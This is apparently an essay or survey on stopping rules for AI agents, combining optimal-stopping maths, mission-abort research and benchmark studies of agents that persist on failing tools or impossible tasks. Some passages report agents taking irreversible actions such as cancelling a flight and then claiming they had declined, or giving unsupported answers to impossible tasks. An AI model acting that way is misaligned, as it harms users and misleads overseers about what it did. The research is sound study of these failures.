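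If compaction and handovers cause much of the drift, the hazard rate should jump at those points instead of rising smoothly with every step. Raising the cap from 100 to 200 steps might add little risk if the whole run fits in the context window, but much more if the extra steps require two compactions. Researchers could test this by running the same task for the same number of steps with zero, one or four compactions, and restoring the original rules after each compaction in half of the runs.

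## When continuing is worth the risk

An agent should take another step if the expected value of continuing, after accounting for the chance that the next step does harm, is higher than the value of stopping now. Mathematicians call the theory of such choices optimal stopping. *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, the opening chapter of Ferguson's textbook, traces it to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s on how long a statistician should keep collecting data. Later uses include selling a house and deciding when to stop testing software for bugs.

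### Working backwards from the cap

Suppose the harness ends every run at step $K$. Let $Y_n$ be the value of stopping after step $n$, and $W_n$ the highest expected value the agent can still achieve from there. At the cap the agent has no choice, so $W_K = Y_K$. One step earlier, it can compare what it has with the expected result of the last step. The better of those two values then settles the choice at the step before, and so on back to the start:

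$$W_n = \max\{Y_n,\ \mathbb{E}[W_{n+1} \mid \text{what the agent has seen so far}]\}.$$

This method, backward induction, finds the best rule for any run with a cap, but it requires a value for every history the agent might have seen. If each step can have 10 results, a 20-step run has $10^{20}$ possible histories. An agent that reads web pages faces far more than 10 possible results per step.

The one-step look-ahead rule is much simpler. It compares stopping now only with taking one more step and then stopping, so the agent stops as soon as

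$$Y_n \ge \mathbb{E}[Y_{n+1} \mid \text{what the agent has seen so far}].$$

The one-step rule can be short-sighted. In the earlier example with scores of 1, 0 and then 2, it stops at once and misses the 2. But it errs only by stopping too early, because if taking one more step and then stopping is better than stopping now, continuing is right whatever comes later.

*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives a condition, which Chow and Robbins introduced in 1961, under which the one-step rule is optimal for a run with a cap. Once stopping looks at least as good as taking one more step and then stopping, that must remain true whatever happens next. Suppose the cap is 20 and the rule favours stopping at step 17. The condition means it would also favour stopping at steps 18 and 19. At step 19, stopping is best because the only alternative is the final step, which looks no better. An agent that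 continued from step 18 would therefore stop at step 19, and that looks no better than stopping at step 18. By the same reasoning, stopping is also best at step 17.

### The burglar problem

In the burglar problem, which the textbook credits to Haggstrom (1966), a burglar keeps everything he has stolen so far but loses it all if the police catch him. An agent working without backups is in a similar position if each step adds useful work but might destroy everything it has done.

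Suppose the agent holds work worth $x$. The next step adds $g$ with probability $1-q$, or loses everything with probability $q$. One more step is worth taking if $(1-q)(x+g) > x$, which means

$$x < \frac{g(1-q)}{q}.$$

With $g = 1$ and $q = 0.02$, the limit is 49, where the 2% chance of losing 49 cancels the 98% chance of gaining 1. The agent's holdings only grow until a disaster ends the run, so stopping remains the better choice once they reach the limit, which makes the one-step rule optimal. The 2016 post *burglar problem* on Richard Weber's Cambridge course blog sets out the backward induction for hauls that vary in size. The limit then has the same form, with the average haul in place of $g$.

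Suppose a disaster also causes other people a loss of 40, perhaps because the agent deletes their files along with its own work. The next step is then worth taking only if $(1-q)(x+g) - 40q > x$, and the limit falls from 49 to 9. An agent that counted only its own losses would take 40 steps too many.

| Agent plans to stop after | Chance of no disaster | Expected value, own losses only | Expected value, including others' losses |
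|---|---|---|---|
| 9 steps | 83% | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| 20 steps | 67% | 13.4 | 0.1 |
| 49 steps | 37% | 18.2 | −6.9 |
| 100 steps | 13% | 13.3 | −21.4 |
| 200 steps | 2% | 3.5 | −35.8 |

If an agent always works until it reaches the cap, raising the cap from 100 to 200 steps lowers the expected value from 13.3 to 3.5, even without counting harm to others.

The one-step rule also works if the hazard rate rises during the run, but it can fail if the hazard falls. Suppose the agent holds 10, the next step has a 10% chance of disaster, and every later step has a 1% chance. One more step would give an expected $0.9 \times 11 = 9.9$, so under the rule the agent would stop. But taking 20 more steps would give an expected 22.3, because one dangerous step leads to many fairly safe ones. The earlier question of whether hazards fall during a task therefore affects which stopping rule to use.

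### A task that may be impossible

Every successful step in the burglar problem adds something, but agents often fail one attempt after another and cannot tell whether the task is possible.

Suppose a task has an 80% chance of being solvable. If it is, each step has a 5% chance of solving it, and a solution is worth 1. Each step also subtracts 0.01 for computing and expected harm combined. For example, computing might cost 0.004, and a 0.1% chance of harm six times as large as the value of a solution would subtract the other 0.006.

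Each failure is weak evidence that the task is impossible. Out of 100 such tasks, 80 are solvable, and the first step solves 4 of them. That leaves 96 unsolved tasks, of which 76 are solvable, so the chance that any one of them is solvable has fallen from 80% to 79.2%. After $n$ failures, the chance is

$$\pi_n = \frac{0.8 \times 0.95^n}{0.8 \times 0.95^n + 0.2}.$$

The next step succeeds with probability $0.05\,\pi_n$, so it is worth its cost of 0.01 only while $\pi_n$ is above 20%.

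| Failures so far | Chance the task is solvable | Chance the next step solves it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 4.00% |
| 10 | 70.5% | 3.53% |
| 20 | 58.9% | 2.95% |
| 35 | 39.9% | 2.00% |
| 55 | 19.2% | 0.96% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 0.12% |

The agent should stop after 55 failures. If each step costs 0.02, it should stop after 35, when $\pi_n$ first falls below 40%. With the same computing cost, a step cost of 0.02 corresponds to a possible harm worth 16 instead of 6. The condition for the one-step rule holds because every failure lowers $\pi_n$. The textbook's proofreading problem has the same structure. The editor stops when the misprints another reading would probably find are no longer worth its cost.

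The agent abandons about 6% of the solvable tasks when it stops after 55 failures. Continuing to a cap of 200 steps raises the share of all tasks it solves from 75% to 80%. But the agent then uses 200 steps on every impossible task, and its expected value per task falls from 0.49 to 0.24.

Overconfidence has a similar effect. An agent that starts out 99% sure that a task is solvable would keep trying until it had failed 117 times, even if it updated its belief correctly after each failure. If it were completely certain, no number of failures would make it stop.

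In this example, the best stopping rule is a step cap, because the agent learns nothing from a failed attempt except that it failed. In practice, an agent may find a promising clue or proof that the task cannot be done, and a good rule would account for either.

### Abandoning a mission to save the system

Stopping has no downside in the examples so far, but an aircraft cannot simply stop in mid-air. Reliability engineers have studied this version of the problem for aircraft, drones and satellites. *Co-optimization of state dependent loading and mission abort policy* (Levitin, Xing and Dai, 2018) describes a mission abort policy as a predefined rule for giving up a task after certain malfunctions and starting a rescue procedure.

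Research on mission abort policies began with Myers (2009), in *Probability of Loss Assessment of Critical k-Out-of-n:G Systems*. Myers studied systems with spare components, such as flight controls that work as long as enough of their parts do. An abort policy can help if recovery takes less time than finishing the mission. According to Karimi, Tavangar and Finkelstein (2025), in *New Optimal Mission Abort Policies for Coherent Systems Using Signature*, Myers proved that such policies reduce the overall chance of failure. In their own example of a system with 10 parts, aborting when the first part fails gives a 14% chance of completing a short mission. Waiting until the fourth part fails raises that chance to 83%, though a later rescue is less likely to succeed.

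*Optimal mission abort policy for the heterogeneous two-component system* (Levitin and Finkelstein, 2026) works out when to abort a computing task. Two virtual machines run the same 100-hour job on different servers, and the job succeeds if either one finishes. Hackers attack each server once every 50 hours on average. A machine has a 70% chance of surviving its first attack, 60% for the second and 52% for the third. The chance falls because the attackers learn from each attempt. To abort, a machine moves its data to safe storage. The transfer takes 80% as long as the machine has been running, and attacks are half as frequent during it. Only one machine can transfer at a time.

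If losing one machine's data is 0.9 times as bad as failing the job, a machine should abort after the first attack it survives, but only if the attack comes within about the first 26 hours. At hour 20, the transfer would take 16 hours and finishing the job would take 80, but by hour 60, the transfer would take 48 hours and finishing only 40. If losing the data is at most 0.1 times as bad, the machines should never abort, and at 0.2 to 0.3 times they should wait for a second attack.

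The same timing problem arises when an agent is moving a company's records to a new database. Early on, it can easily stop and restore the old version, but near the end, undoing the work might take more steps and be riskier than finishing it.

The damage may also be hidden. *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (Sun, Hu and Ye, 2025) simulates a drone that inspects power lines on a 160-minute mission and needs up to 25 minutes to fly home. Every minute, a monitor shows a green or red light. The light is red 90% of the time if the drone has a defect and 26% of the time if it does not. If the chance of a defect was 10%, one red light raises it to 28% and a second to 56%.

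In a simplified version of the model, early in the mission the drone should turn back if the chance of a defect is high enough. Late in the mission, it should never turn back. In between, it should turn back only if the chance of a defect is in a middle range. If a defect is nearly certain at that point, the drone should continue, presumably because a defective drone may also crash on the way home, so turning back would give up the inspection for little extra safety.

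Simple rules came fairly close to the best policy. In simulations with deliberately high failure rates, the best policy completed 68.1% of missions and lost 18.8% of the drones. A rule that turned back after a set number of red lights within a set period completed 66.8% and lost 19.8%. Its average cost was 5% higher than the best policy's, or 16% higher when the time from defect to failure was less regular. This is encouraging for operators of AI agents, because counting failed checks in a harness is much easier than solving a full stopping problem.

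### Stopping rules for language models

*Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) applies optimal stopping to language models working through maths problems. A correct answer is worth 1, a wrong answer 0, and abstaining earns a fixed reward, such as 0.3 if a person can then take over. The value of continuing is therefore the chance that the final answer will be correct, given the text so far. The model should abstain as soon as this chance falls below the reward for abstaining. The rule applies after every token rather than every step.

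A small neural network estimated the chance of success from the language model's internal activity. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini answered 16% correctly when it never abstained. When it abstained on 90% of the problems, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the best method that could abstain only at a fixed point. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best fixed-point method. Both models are small and old, and few users would accept a system that declines nine problems out of ten. Still, the models' internal activity evidently contained a useful warning of failure before they finished answering.

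With perfect estimates, this rule never does worse on average than always finishing, because it abandons an attempt only when abstaining is worth more. But it can stop too early, because it doesn't account for the option to continue for a while and abstain later. Suppose abstaining is worth 0.3, the current chance of success is 25%, and another page of work would show that the chance is either 50% or zero, with equal probability. The agent could then finish in the first case and abstain in the second. That plan is worth $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.4$, so the extra page is worth writing if the penalty for it is less than 0.1.

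The same rule can take harm into account. Davidov and colleagues' main results hold for any reward with fixed upper and lower limits, so a disaster could count as a large negative reward. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success and a 1% chance of causing harm with a reward of $-40$. Continuing is worth $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, less than the 0.3 for handing over to a person, so the agent should stop even though it would probably succeed.

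Existing rules of this kind mostly consider the amount of computation used instead. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GainCtrl*, developed a controller for agents that use tools and can attempt a task several times. It predicts how far the current attempt will improve on the best score so far, and ends the attempt when the expected gain is too small. A worse result counts as no gain rather than a loss. This makes sense in their simulated tasks, where every attempt starts afresh and only the best result counts, but not for an agent that can delete real files. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) likewise defines the value of stopping as correctness minus a penalty for the tokens used. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, found no method that directly trained the decision to stop in systems where one agent coordinates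 others.

### Poor estimates and disputed harms

All these rules depend on estimates that may be wrong. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) analyses how such errors affect an agent that chooses how many tools to acquire from a ranked list. The agent's total loss is the sum of its wrong decisions to stop or continue, each weighted by how much better the other choice would have been. A bad estimate therefore adds no loss if it still leads to the right decision, and little if the two options were almost equally good.

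In the burglar problem, for example, an agent that stops after 40 or 60 steps instead of the optimal 49 loses about 2% of the achievable value. But when a disaster also causes a loss of 40 to others, stopping after 20 steps instead of the optimal 9 loses more than 90%, because the best achievable value is then so small that a modest error can eliminate it.

The kind of accuracy the estimates need also depends on how the operator sets the rule. If the operator wants the agent to abstain on the least promising 10% of problems, the estimates only need to rank the problems correctly. If the operator instead sets the reward for abstaining to what a handover is worth, an estimated 30% chance of success has to match a real 30% chance. Davidov and colleagues found room for improvement in this second case. They also note that a fixed reward for abstaining is unrealistic, since giving up on a nearly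 solved problem wastes more than giving up at the start.

The theory also assumes that the operator knows the hazard, which is as hard to establish from a short record as a 99% horizon. In the burglar problem with a harm of 40 to others, the agent should not start if the hazard is above 2.4%, but should continue for 959 steps if it is 0.1%. An operator who has seen a hundred safe steps cannot tell which case applies.

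An operator may also miss the warning signs. Levitin and Xing (2026), in *Optimizing Mission Abort Policy with Threshold Voting of Imperfect Shock Detectors*, note that most abort models assume shocks are detected perfectly. If an agent damages a file without triggering an error message, its harness has no warning sign to count.

Even when people know the probabilities, they may disagree about how bad a harm would be. In the burglar example, each unit of harm to others lowers the limit by one step. If one person rates the harm of a privacy breach at 20 and another rates it at 45, the first would allow 29 steps and the second only 4.

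Karimi and colleagues describe maximising the chance of completing the mission while keeping the chance of survival above a chosen minimum, an approach that does not require setting a penalty. An operator could similarly require that no more than 10% of runs end in disaster, which allows five steps if the hazard is 2% per step. A penalty of 44 for the harm to others would give the same limit, so choosing 10% still implies a judgement about how bad the harm is.

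## Why trained agents often do not stop

An optimal stopping rule compares the likely gain from another step with the resources it uses and the risk it adds, but training often gives an agent no reason to make this comparison. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks many times, and training makes the choices that led to higher rewards more likely. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else, with no penalty for extra steps. An agent that quits gets 0, while one that continues and has a probability $p$ of eventually succeeding gets $p$ on average. Continuing is therefore better whenever success is still possible, and it is never worse.

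In the earlier example of a task that might be impossible, the only reason the agent should eventually give up is that each step carries a penalty. If the reward included no such penalty, the agent would still gain by continuing, however many attempts had failed. This kind of reward also ignores harm to other people, so a dangerous step is worth as much to the agent as a safe one with the same chance of success.

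### Paying an agent to give up

Developers can make quitting worthwhile by penalising wrong results, or by rewarding the agent when it abstains, for example by reporting that it lacks the information to answer. If a correct result earns 1, a wrong one loses $w$ and abstaining earns $a$, an attempt is worth making only if $p - w(1-p) > a$, which means

$$p > \frac{a+w}{1+w}.$$

With no penalty for failure and no reward for abstaining, the threshold for attempting a task is zero. *TIAR* (2026) analyses a scheme with a failure penalty of $w = 1$ and an abstention reward of $a = 0$, under which an agent should abstain whenever its chance of success is below 50%.

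Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, tested payments for abstaining on search agents built from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. A wrong answer earned 0. These agents had first learned from examples of good searches:

| Payment for abstaining | Abstained | Correct, out of all questions | Correct, out of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 55.2% | 55.9% |
| 0.2 | 23.9% | 48.8% | 64.9% |
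| 0.8 | 44.1% | 42.6% | 74.7% |
| Adjusted to each question | 19.2% | 52.9% | 66.2% |

Without a reward for abstaining, the agent almost never abstained, which is consistent with the argument. A fixed reward made its answers more reliable, but the agent also gave up on questions it could have answered. Adjusting the reward for each question's difficulty avoided much of that loss. The researchers measured how often an ordinary agent answered each training question correctly, then gave a larger reward for abstaining on the questions it usually got wrong. In the version shown here, the reward started at about 0.45 for a question with a 5% success rate and 0.13 for one with a 50% success rate.

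Rewarding abstention can also ruin training. When the agent had no example searches to learn from, a reward of only 0.05 for abstaining made it abstain on 99.9% of questions and answer none correctly. Early in training, the agent could not yet carry out a search, so abstaining was probably a surer way to earn reward. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives a theoretical account of such collapses. They happen partly because many training methods compare several attempts at the same question. If the agent abstains every time, all the attempts earn the same reward, and it learns nothing from the comparison. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that penalising agents for abstaining on answerable questions restored much of their accuracy.

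An agent may also abstain too rarely to learn that abstaining earns a higher reward than a wrong answer. *Knowing When to Quit: Diagnosing and Training LLMs to Abort Futile Reasoning* (2026) gives a model 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, but finds that training with this reward alone would take far too many attempts. The paper therefore replaces the ending of each failed attempt with a refusal and adds both the original and the edited version to the training data.

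All these schemes reward the final response, so an agent could still search for any number of steps before abstaining. Rewards that depend on the number of steps affect persistence more directly, and some encourage it. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives 1 for success, −1 for failure, and a bonus of 0.1 for each round of tool use, with the total bonus capped at 1. When the bonus is at full strength, an agent that fails after ten rounds scores 0, while one that gives up after two rounds scores −0.8.

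Even a penalty for long runs may not make giving up worthwhile. *Bench2Robust* (2026) gives full reward for a task completed within 12 steps and 60% for one completed in 32. This penalty applies only to completed tasks, so it encourages the agent to finish sooner but gives it no reason to abandon a task it cannot finish. The reward does fall to zero if the agent makes the same call four times.

*CARE-PO* (2026) provides better evidence that penalizing steps can help. In 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models on the assistant benchmark GAIA, the agents could have skipped or merged 68% of their tool calls. Training with a reward for efficiency raised the success rate and reduced the number of calls in five of six settings. In the sixth, the agent matched its original success rate with 58.6% fewer calls. However, *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training may teach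 an agent to avoid tools altogether.

### A useless tool that agents keep using

An agent can recognise that its last few steps achieved nothing and still take more of the same kind. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents questions that required facts from two paragraphs. Each agent had a budget of eight actions and could search ten paragraphs, look up a keyword or submit an answer. In some runs, the search tool returned paragraphs from an unrelated question without reporting an error. This failure lasted the whole run in some cases but ended after one to three bad results in others, so giving up immediately was not always right.

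After each result, the researchers asked the agent whether the result had been useful, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the question could not influence its run. The agents whose judgements they recorded called the failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Most of them also recognised useful paragraphs, but Search-R1, an agent that had learned to search through reinforcement learning, called 89% of real results useless too, so its judgements carry little information.

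Five of the seven agents rarely acted on these judgements. After five useless results in a row, they submitted an answer on at most 7% of questions and otherwise kept searching until the budget ran out. Stopping would often have produced a correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one. When the harness forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right from memory.

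The agents' basic instructions were partly to blame. They mentioned neither the budget nor the fact that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so they gave the agents no reason to limit their searches.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues compared runs at the same point in time to find out what made agents stop when they did. Suppose two runs have each reached their fifth result. All five results were useless in the first run, while only the second result was useful in the other. An agent that tracks consecutive useless results should be more likely to stop in the first run, but an agent that stops at a fixed time, or just before a deadline, should be equally likely to stop in both.

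The "time-matched contrast" is the chance of stopping in the first kind of run minus the chance in the second. For the four open models without help, it ranged from −0.11 to −0.02, so a longer series of useless results did not make them more likely to stop. A negative value can be reasonable, because an agent that has already found something useful may have enough to answer. A further analysis that allowed for this still found that each additional useless result slightly lowered the small models' chance of answering. The contrast was also negative on 300 new questions.

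### Telling an agent about its budget

Zhang, Wan and colleagues then tried several remedies. They told agents about the budget and showed them how many actions remained, or wrote a stopping rule into the prompt telling them to answer after five useless results in a row. In another version, the harness enforced this rule by removing the search tools at that point, so that the agent could only answer. The table gives the success rate averaged over six conditions, ranging from a working tool to one that failed throughout:

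| Model | No help | Budget stated | Rule stated | Rule enforced | Budget stated and rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | 20.6% | 23.7% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | 26.7% | 32.8% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | 43.9% | 47.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | 52.6% | 57.2% | 57.8% |

Telling the models their budget led to about the same success rate as enforcing the rule. But when the budget doubled from 8 actions to 16, the three small models that were told their budget typically answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. When the tool was failing, they made about twice as many calls but answered no more questions correctly. Under the enforced rule, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B still answered at the sixth action. Qwen2.5-7B often answered earlier because, even without help, it tended to stop after one bad result.

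Here, the larger budget made runs longer without any benefit. Searching a fixed collection of paragraphs is harmless, but if each extra call had carried a small risk of damage, the small models would have taken on that risk for nothing. The larger Qwen3-32B answered only about one action later, but it also made 46% more calls for no gain.

Agents that know their budget do not always use it up. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a data-search agent that was told its limit at the start and warned after using about 80% of it. With limits of 30 calls or more, the agent averaged about 11 turns on one set of questions and 13 on another, even when it could make 50 calls. Its data source worked, so the agent could stop when it found the answer. Continuing until the budget runs out may mainly be a problem when an agent finds nothing.

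The unit used to measure a budget can also change what an agent does. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, one prompt limited the number of code blocks and included advice to put several calls in each block. An agent could stay within this limit without making fewer calls. A second prompt prevented this by making every call count toward the limit.

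### Putting the rule in the harness

The stopping rule helped much more when the harness enforced it than when the prompt only stated it. Enforcing the rule raised the four open models' success rates by 2.6 to 6.4 points, while stating it changed them by between −0.9 and +1.7 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 9.7 points from the enforced rule and 4.3 from the stated one, though the 4.3 comes from a smaller set of questions. Showing three of the open models a running count of useless results did not make them stop based on that count.

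When the prompt said that each call deducted 0.05 points and a correct answer earned 1, Haiku answered almost every question and scored 5.3 points higher than with the enforced rule. This shows that some agents respond to step penalties without further training. But the timing of Haiku's stops still did not follow the evidence, so the result is not evidence that the penalty helped it recognise a failing tool.

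The enforced rule has drawbacks. Judging each result takes extra calls to the model, although a simple keyword search of the agent's own reasoning worked almost as well for three of the four open models. A more serious problem is choosing how many useless results should trigger the rule. The threshold was five, for tools that recovered after at most three failures. When the tool recovered only after five, enforcing the rule lowered success by 21 points for Qwen3-8B and 14 for Qwen3-32B. The rule also made agents answer from memory, and those answers can be wrong. A harness could instead require the agent to stop safely and report what it tried.

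Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception. Without help, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer after a longer failure than after a shorter one at the same step, and it answered 69 of the 100 questions on which the tool failed throughout. But the enforced rule took effect on 65 of those questions, and on 29 of these the unaided model had used its whole budget. Enforcing the rule raised the model's success rate with a failing tool from 40% to 51%, but the gain over all six conditions was only 2.2 points, which could be chance.

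With extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B answered 97% of the failing-tool questions from memory, up from 11%, but it also stopped too early in other cases. When the tool recovered after two failures, the model answered before receiving any real result on 47% of questions. Search-R1, whose training rewarded only correct answers, used up its budget on 45% of the failing-tool questions and was no more likely to stop after a longer failure. This is consistent with the argument about incentives, but results from one agent are not enough to establish that the reward was the cause.

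### Tasks an agent should abandon

Agents have similar trouble on broader tests. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks that differed in one detail. The agent should complete one task in each pair and abandon the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses fails every pair. In one pair, the agent must write a briefing from an approved 2024 policy document. It should abandon the task when the official register lists the approved version as 2025.

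The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly handled both the version it should do and the version it should abandon in 59.5% of task pairs. On average, models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should do and 59.1% of those they should abandon. Only Claude Opus 4.7 was better at abandoning tasks than at doing them. Success on one version of a pair did not predict success on the other, so training models to complete tasks better may not make them better at stopping.

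On some tasks, the problem became apparent only after the agent had started work. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent continued after a tool result had shown the problem. This may be the same gap between judgement and action, but an agent can also read a result without noticing what it implies. In the worst cases, which made up 2.6% of the runs that called for abstaining, the agent took an irreversible action and then said it had declined the task. On one task, for example, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

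In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made tasks impossible by removing tools. Their method, FeasiGen, ran several strong models on a task and removed the tools that every successful run had used. Human reviewers checked a sample of the altered tasks and confirmed that about 95% were impossible. The agents were told to judge whether each task was feasible before starting, and to stop if it was not. GPT-5.5 still continued on 23.5% of the impossible tasks, and Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%. Runs that continued and failed used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as runs that stopped correctly.

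Some wrong decisions to continue did not lead to long runs. The researchers read 100 cases in which an agent had apparently completed an impossible task. In 91 of them, the agent had given an answer without calling any required tool. The researchers suspect it had memorised the answers during training. The share of such cases is unclear, because the paper's counts of "correctly completed" impossible tasks exactly match its counts of all wrong continuations.

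Agents stopped far more often on impossible tasks when one model listed the capabilities the task required and another carried out the plan. Qwen3.5-122B continued on 57.8% of impossible tasks when it worked alone, but on only 2.6% when it planned for GPT-OSS-120B. Listing the required tools probably exposed what was missing. A planner that rejected too many tasks would also score well on this test, so operators should check such a system on feasible tasks too.

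*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 889 questions with no proper answer, for example because they relied on a false assumption. The agents could make up to eight searches, and their instructions did not mention refusing. The best model declined for the right reason on 42.9% of questions. Nine of the ten did worse with the search tool than without it. Qwen3.6-27B, for example, fell from 34.4% to 16.2%, and on 54.8% of questions it used up its searches without responding. GPT-5.4 almost never ran out of searches, but it gave an unfounded answer 72.7% of the time.

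Agents gave the right reason in 84.7–98.4% of their refusals. This figure covers only agents that refused, so Xie and colleagues go too far in concluding from it that the main difficulty is committing to a refusal. Among runs that ended before the search limit, only 40.7–60.4% contained decisive evidence that the question was faulty. In the others, the agent may not have known. In 11.6–57.9% of the runs with such evidence, the agent kept searching after finding it, which is a clearer sign of a stopping problem.

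### Stopping without enough evidence

Making agents quicker to stop can lead them to declare success too early. In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) proposes evidence-carrying termination, which lets an agent declare a task complete only if it can support every part of its answer. Suppose a user asks for a company's total sales in March. The agent has to identify the records it used and the calculation it made. An ordinary program then checks that the records exist, belong to the right company and month, and produce the stated total. If any check fails, the agent has to continue.

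In the main test, 66 runs started from finished work and 66 from unfinished work. On the unfinished work, agents using this check never stopped without support, while agents using an existing stopping controller did so in 40 runs. Across all 132 runs, the check led to 97 supported completions and the controller to 92. A language model that read the full record and decided whether to stop allowed 18 unsupported stops and rejected 21 of the 66 finished answers.

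The perfect score is partly due to the study's design, because Liu used artificial tasks and mostly inserted the kinds of fault the program checks for. The check also added about 0.9 turns and 4,653 tokens per run, and it cannot detect a false record or a missing requirement. Above all, it only controls when an agent may claim success. An agent given an impossible task could keep failing the check until it reached the cap, so a harness would also need a rule for giving up, such as the one about five useless results.

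An agent may also stop early because it prefers a smaller reward now. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) offered agents one point immediately or two if they waited for 20 steps. Agents claimed the single point early in 14,025 of 84,540 runs (16.6%). About 6% of all runs ended this way at the first step. After that, the chance of an early claim in the remaining runs averaged less than 1% per step. This chance may have fallen because the study combined impatient and patient models, like the mixture of easy and hard tasks discussed earlier. Most of the models were small or old. Since the agents knew that waiting would earn more, the experiment measures whether they kept to a plan, not whether they could tell that a task was finished.

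### Teaching an agent when it knows enough

*CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained small Qwen models to decide when to stop gathering information. In one experiment, a simulated doctor questioned a patient, and after each answer the model decided whether to continue or make a diagnosis. The researchers looked for conversations in which a single answer sharply raised the chance of a correct diagnosis, and labelled these "stop". They then made a copy of each, replaced the last question and answer with less useful ones, and labelled the copy "continue". Because the two versions had the same length and were otherwise identical, the model had to learn which information mattered. Each example also included a written reason for the decision.

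This training worked better than asking a fixed number of questions. Ordinary training on examples of stopping and continuing mainly taught the model to stop as conversations got longer, whatever they contained. A version for maths problems was also more accurate with less reasoning.

The skill carried over only partly to skin diseases, which the training had not covered. The model still did better than asking a fixed number of questions, but by a smaller margin. The untrained model and the one with ordinary training did worse than asking a fixed number. Liu, Qu and colleagues trained separate models for medicine and maths, so they did not test whether learning to stop in one field helps in another. In both experiments, a wrong decision could not damage anything outside the conversation.

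The evidence for the written reasons is weaker than the evidence for the matched pairs. When the researchers tested whether models could tell the matched conversations apart, the base model was right 56.7% of the time, the model trained on pairs without reasons 84.9%, and the full version, which included the reasons, 66.3%. They argue from a separate analysis of the models' internal activity that the reasons produced more general knowledge, but that analysis used only about 30 test conversations.

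### Judgement, belief or action

An agent that should stop may misjudge its situation, overestimate the value of continuing, or recognize that it should stop but continue anyway. In the failing-tool experiment, agents mostly judged their situation correctly. In tests with missing tools or faulty questions, many agents seem never to have identified the problem, and the separate planner's success suggests that asking for a judgement at the right moment can help.

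Beliefs about the value of continuing are harder to measure. *BAGEN* found only a weak correlation, about 0.35, between an agent's general ability and its awareness of its budget. Zhang, Wan and colleagues asked agents to estimate their chances of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. Qwen3-8B was too optimistic about continuing and Qwen2.5-7B about answering immediately, so no single bias explains why agents persist. When their own estimates favoured answering immediately, Llama-3.1-8B did so only about 5% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B about 11%. These self-reports may not reflect what drives the agents' choices, but they make it less likely that mistaken beliefs are the main cause.

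The main problem with agents like these is that they don't act on their own judgements. The enforced rule improved results by making them act on the judgements they already made. It is less clear whether the usual training reward caused the problem. Researchers could test this by training two copies of the same model, one with a small penalty per step and one without, and then giving both a failing tool. If the reward is responsible, the penalized copy should be more likely to stop as useless results accumulate, and doubling its budget should not change when it stops.

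## How the chance of a forbidden action grows with persistence

An agent that keeps working when it should stop has more chances to do something its operator has forbidden. OpenAI raised this concern about its long-running models in July 2026, after failures during internal use led it to pause access to one of them. How fast the risk grows depends on what else could end the run. An agent that finishes its task quickly has little time to cause harm, even with a very high step cap, but if the task is impossible and the agent never gives up, it runs until the harness stops it.

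### Three ways for a run to end

Bouke describes this with a competing-hazards model, a type of model common in medical statistics. A patient who dies of a heart attack can no longer die of cancer, so a study of cancer deaths has to account for heart attacks. Similarly, an agent that completes its task or stops safely can no longer cause an out-of-scope effect in that run.

At each step, a run that is still going may succeed with probability $s$, stop safely with probability $g$, or cause an out-of-scope effect with probability $e$. Otherwise it continues. Bouke counts "attempts", which can be single steps. The chance that a run ends at any given step is $h = s + g + e$. For an out-of-scope effect to happen at step $t$, the run must first get through $t-1$ steps without ending, which has probability $(1-h)^{t-1}$. If the hazards stay constant, the chance of such an effect by step $K$ is

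$$F(K) = \sum_{t=1}^{K} e(1-h)^{t-1} = \frac{e}{h}\left[1-(1-h)^K\right].$$

Suppose the hazard of an out-of-scope effect is always $e = 0.0001$, or one in 10,000 per step. The other hazards in this table are also invented:

| Task and agent | Cap of 100 | Cap of 200 | Cap of 1,000 | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable task, no safe stopping ($s = 0.02$, $g = 0$) | 0.43% | 0.49% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
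| Impossible task, no safe stopping ($s = 0$, $g = 0$) | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 100% |
| Impossible task, safe stopping ($s = 0$, $g = 0.01$) | 0.63% | 0.86% | 0.99% | 0.99% |

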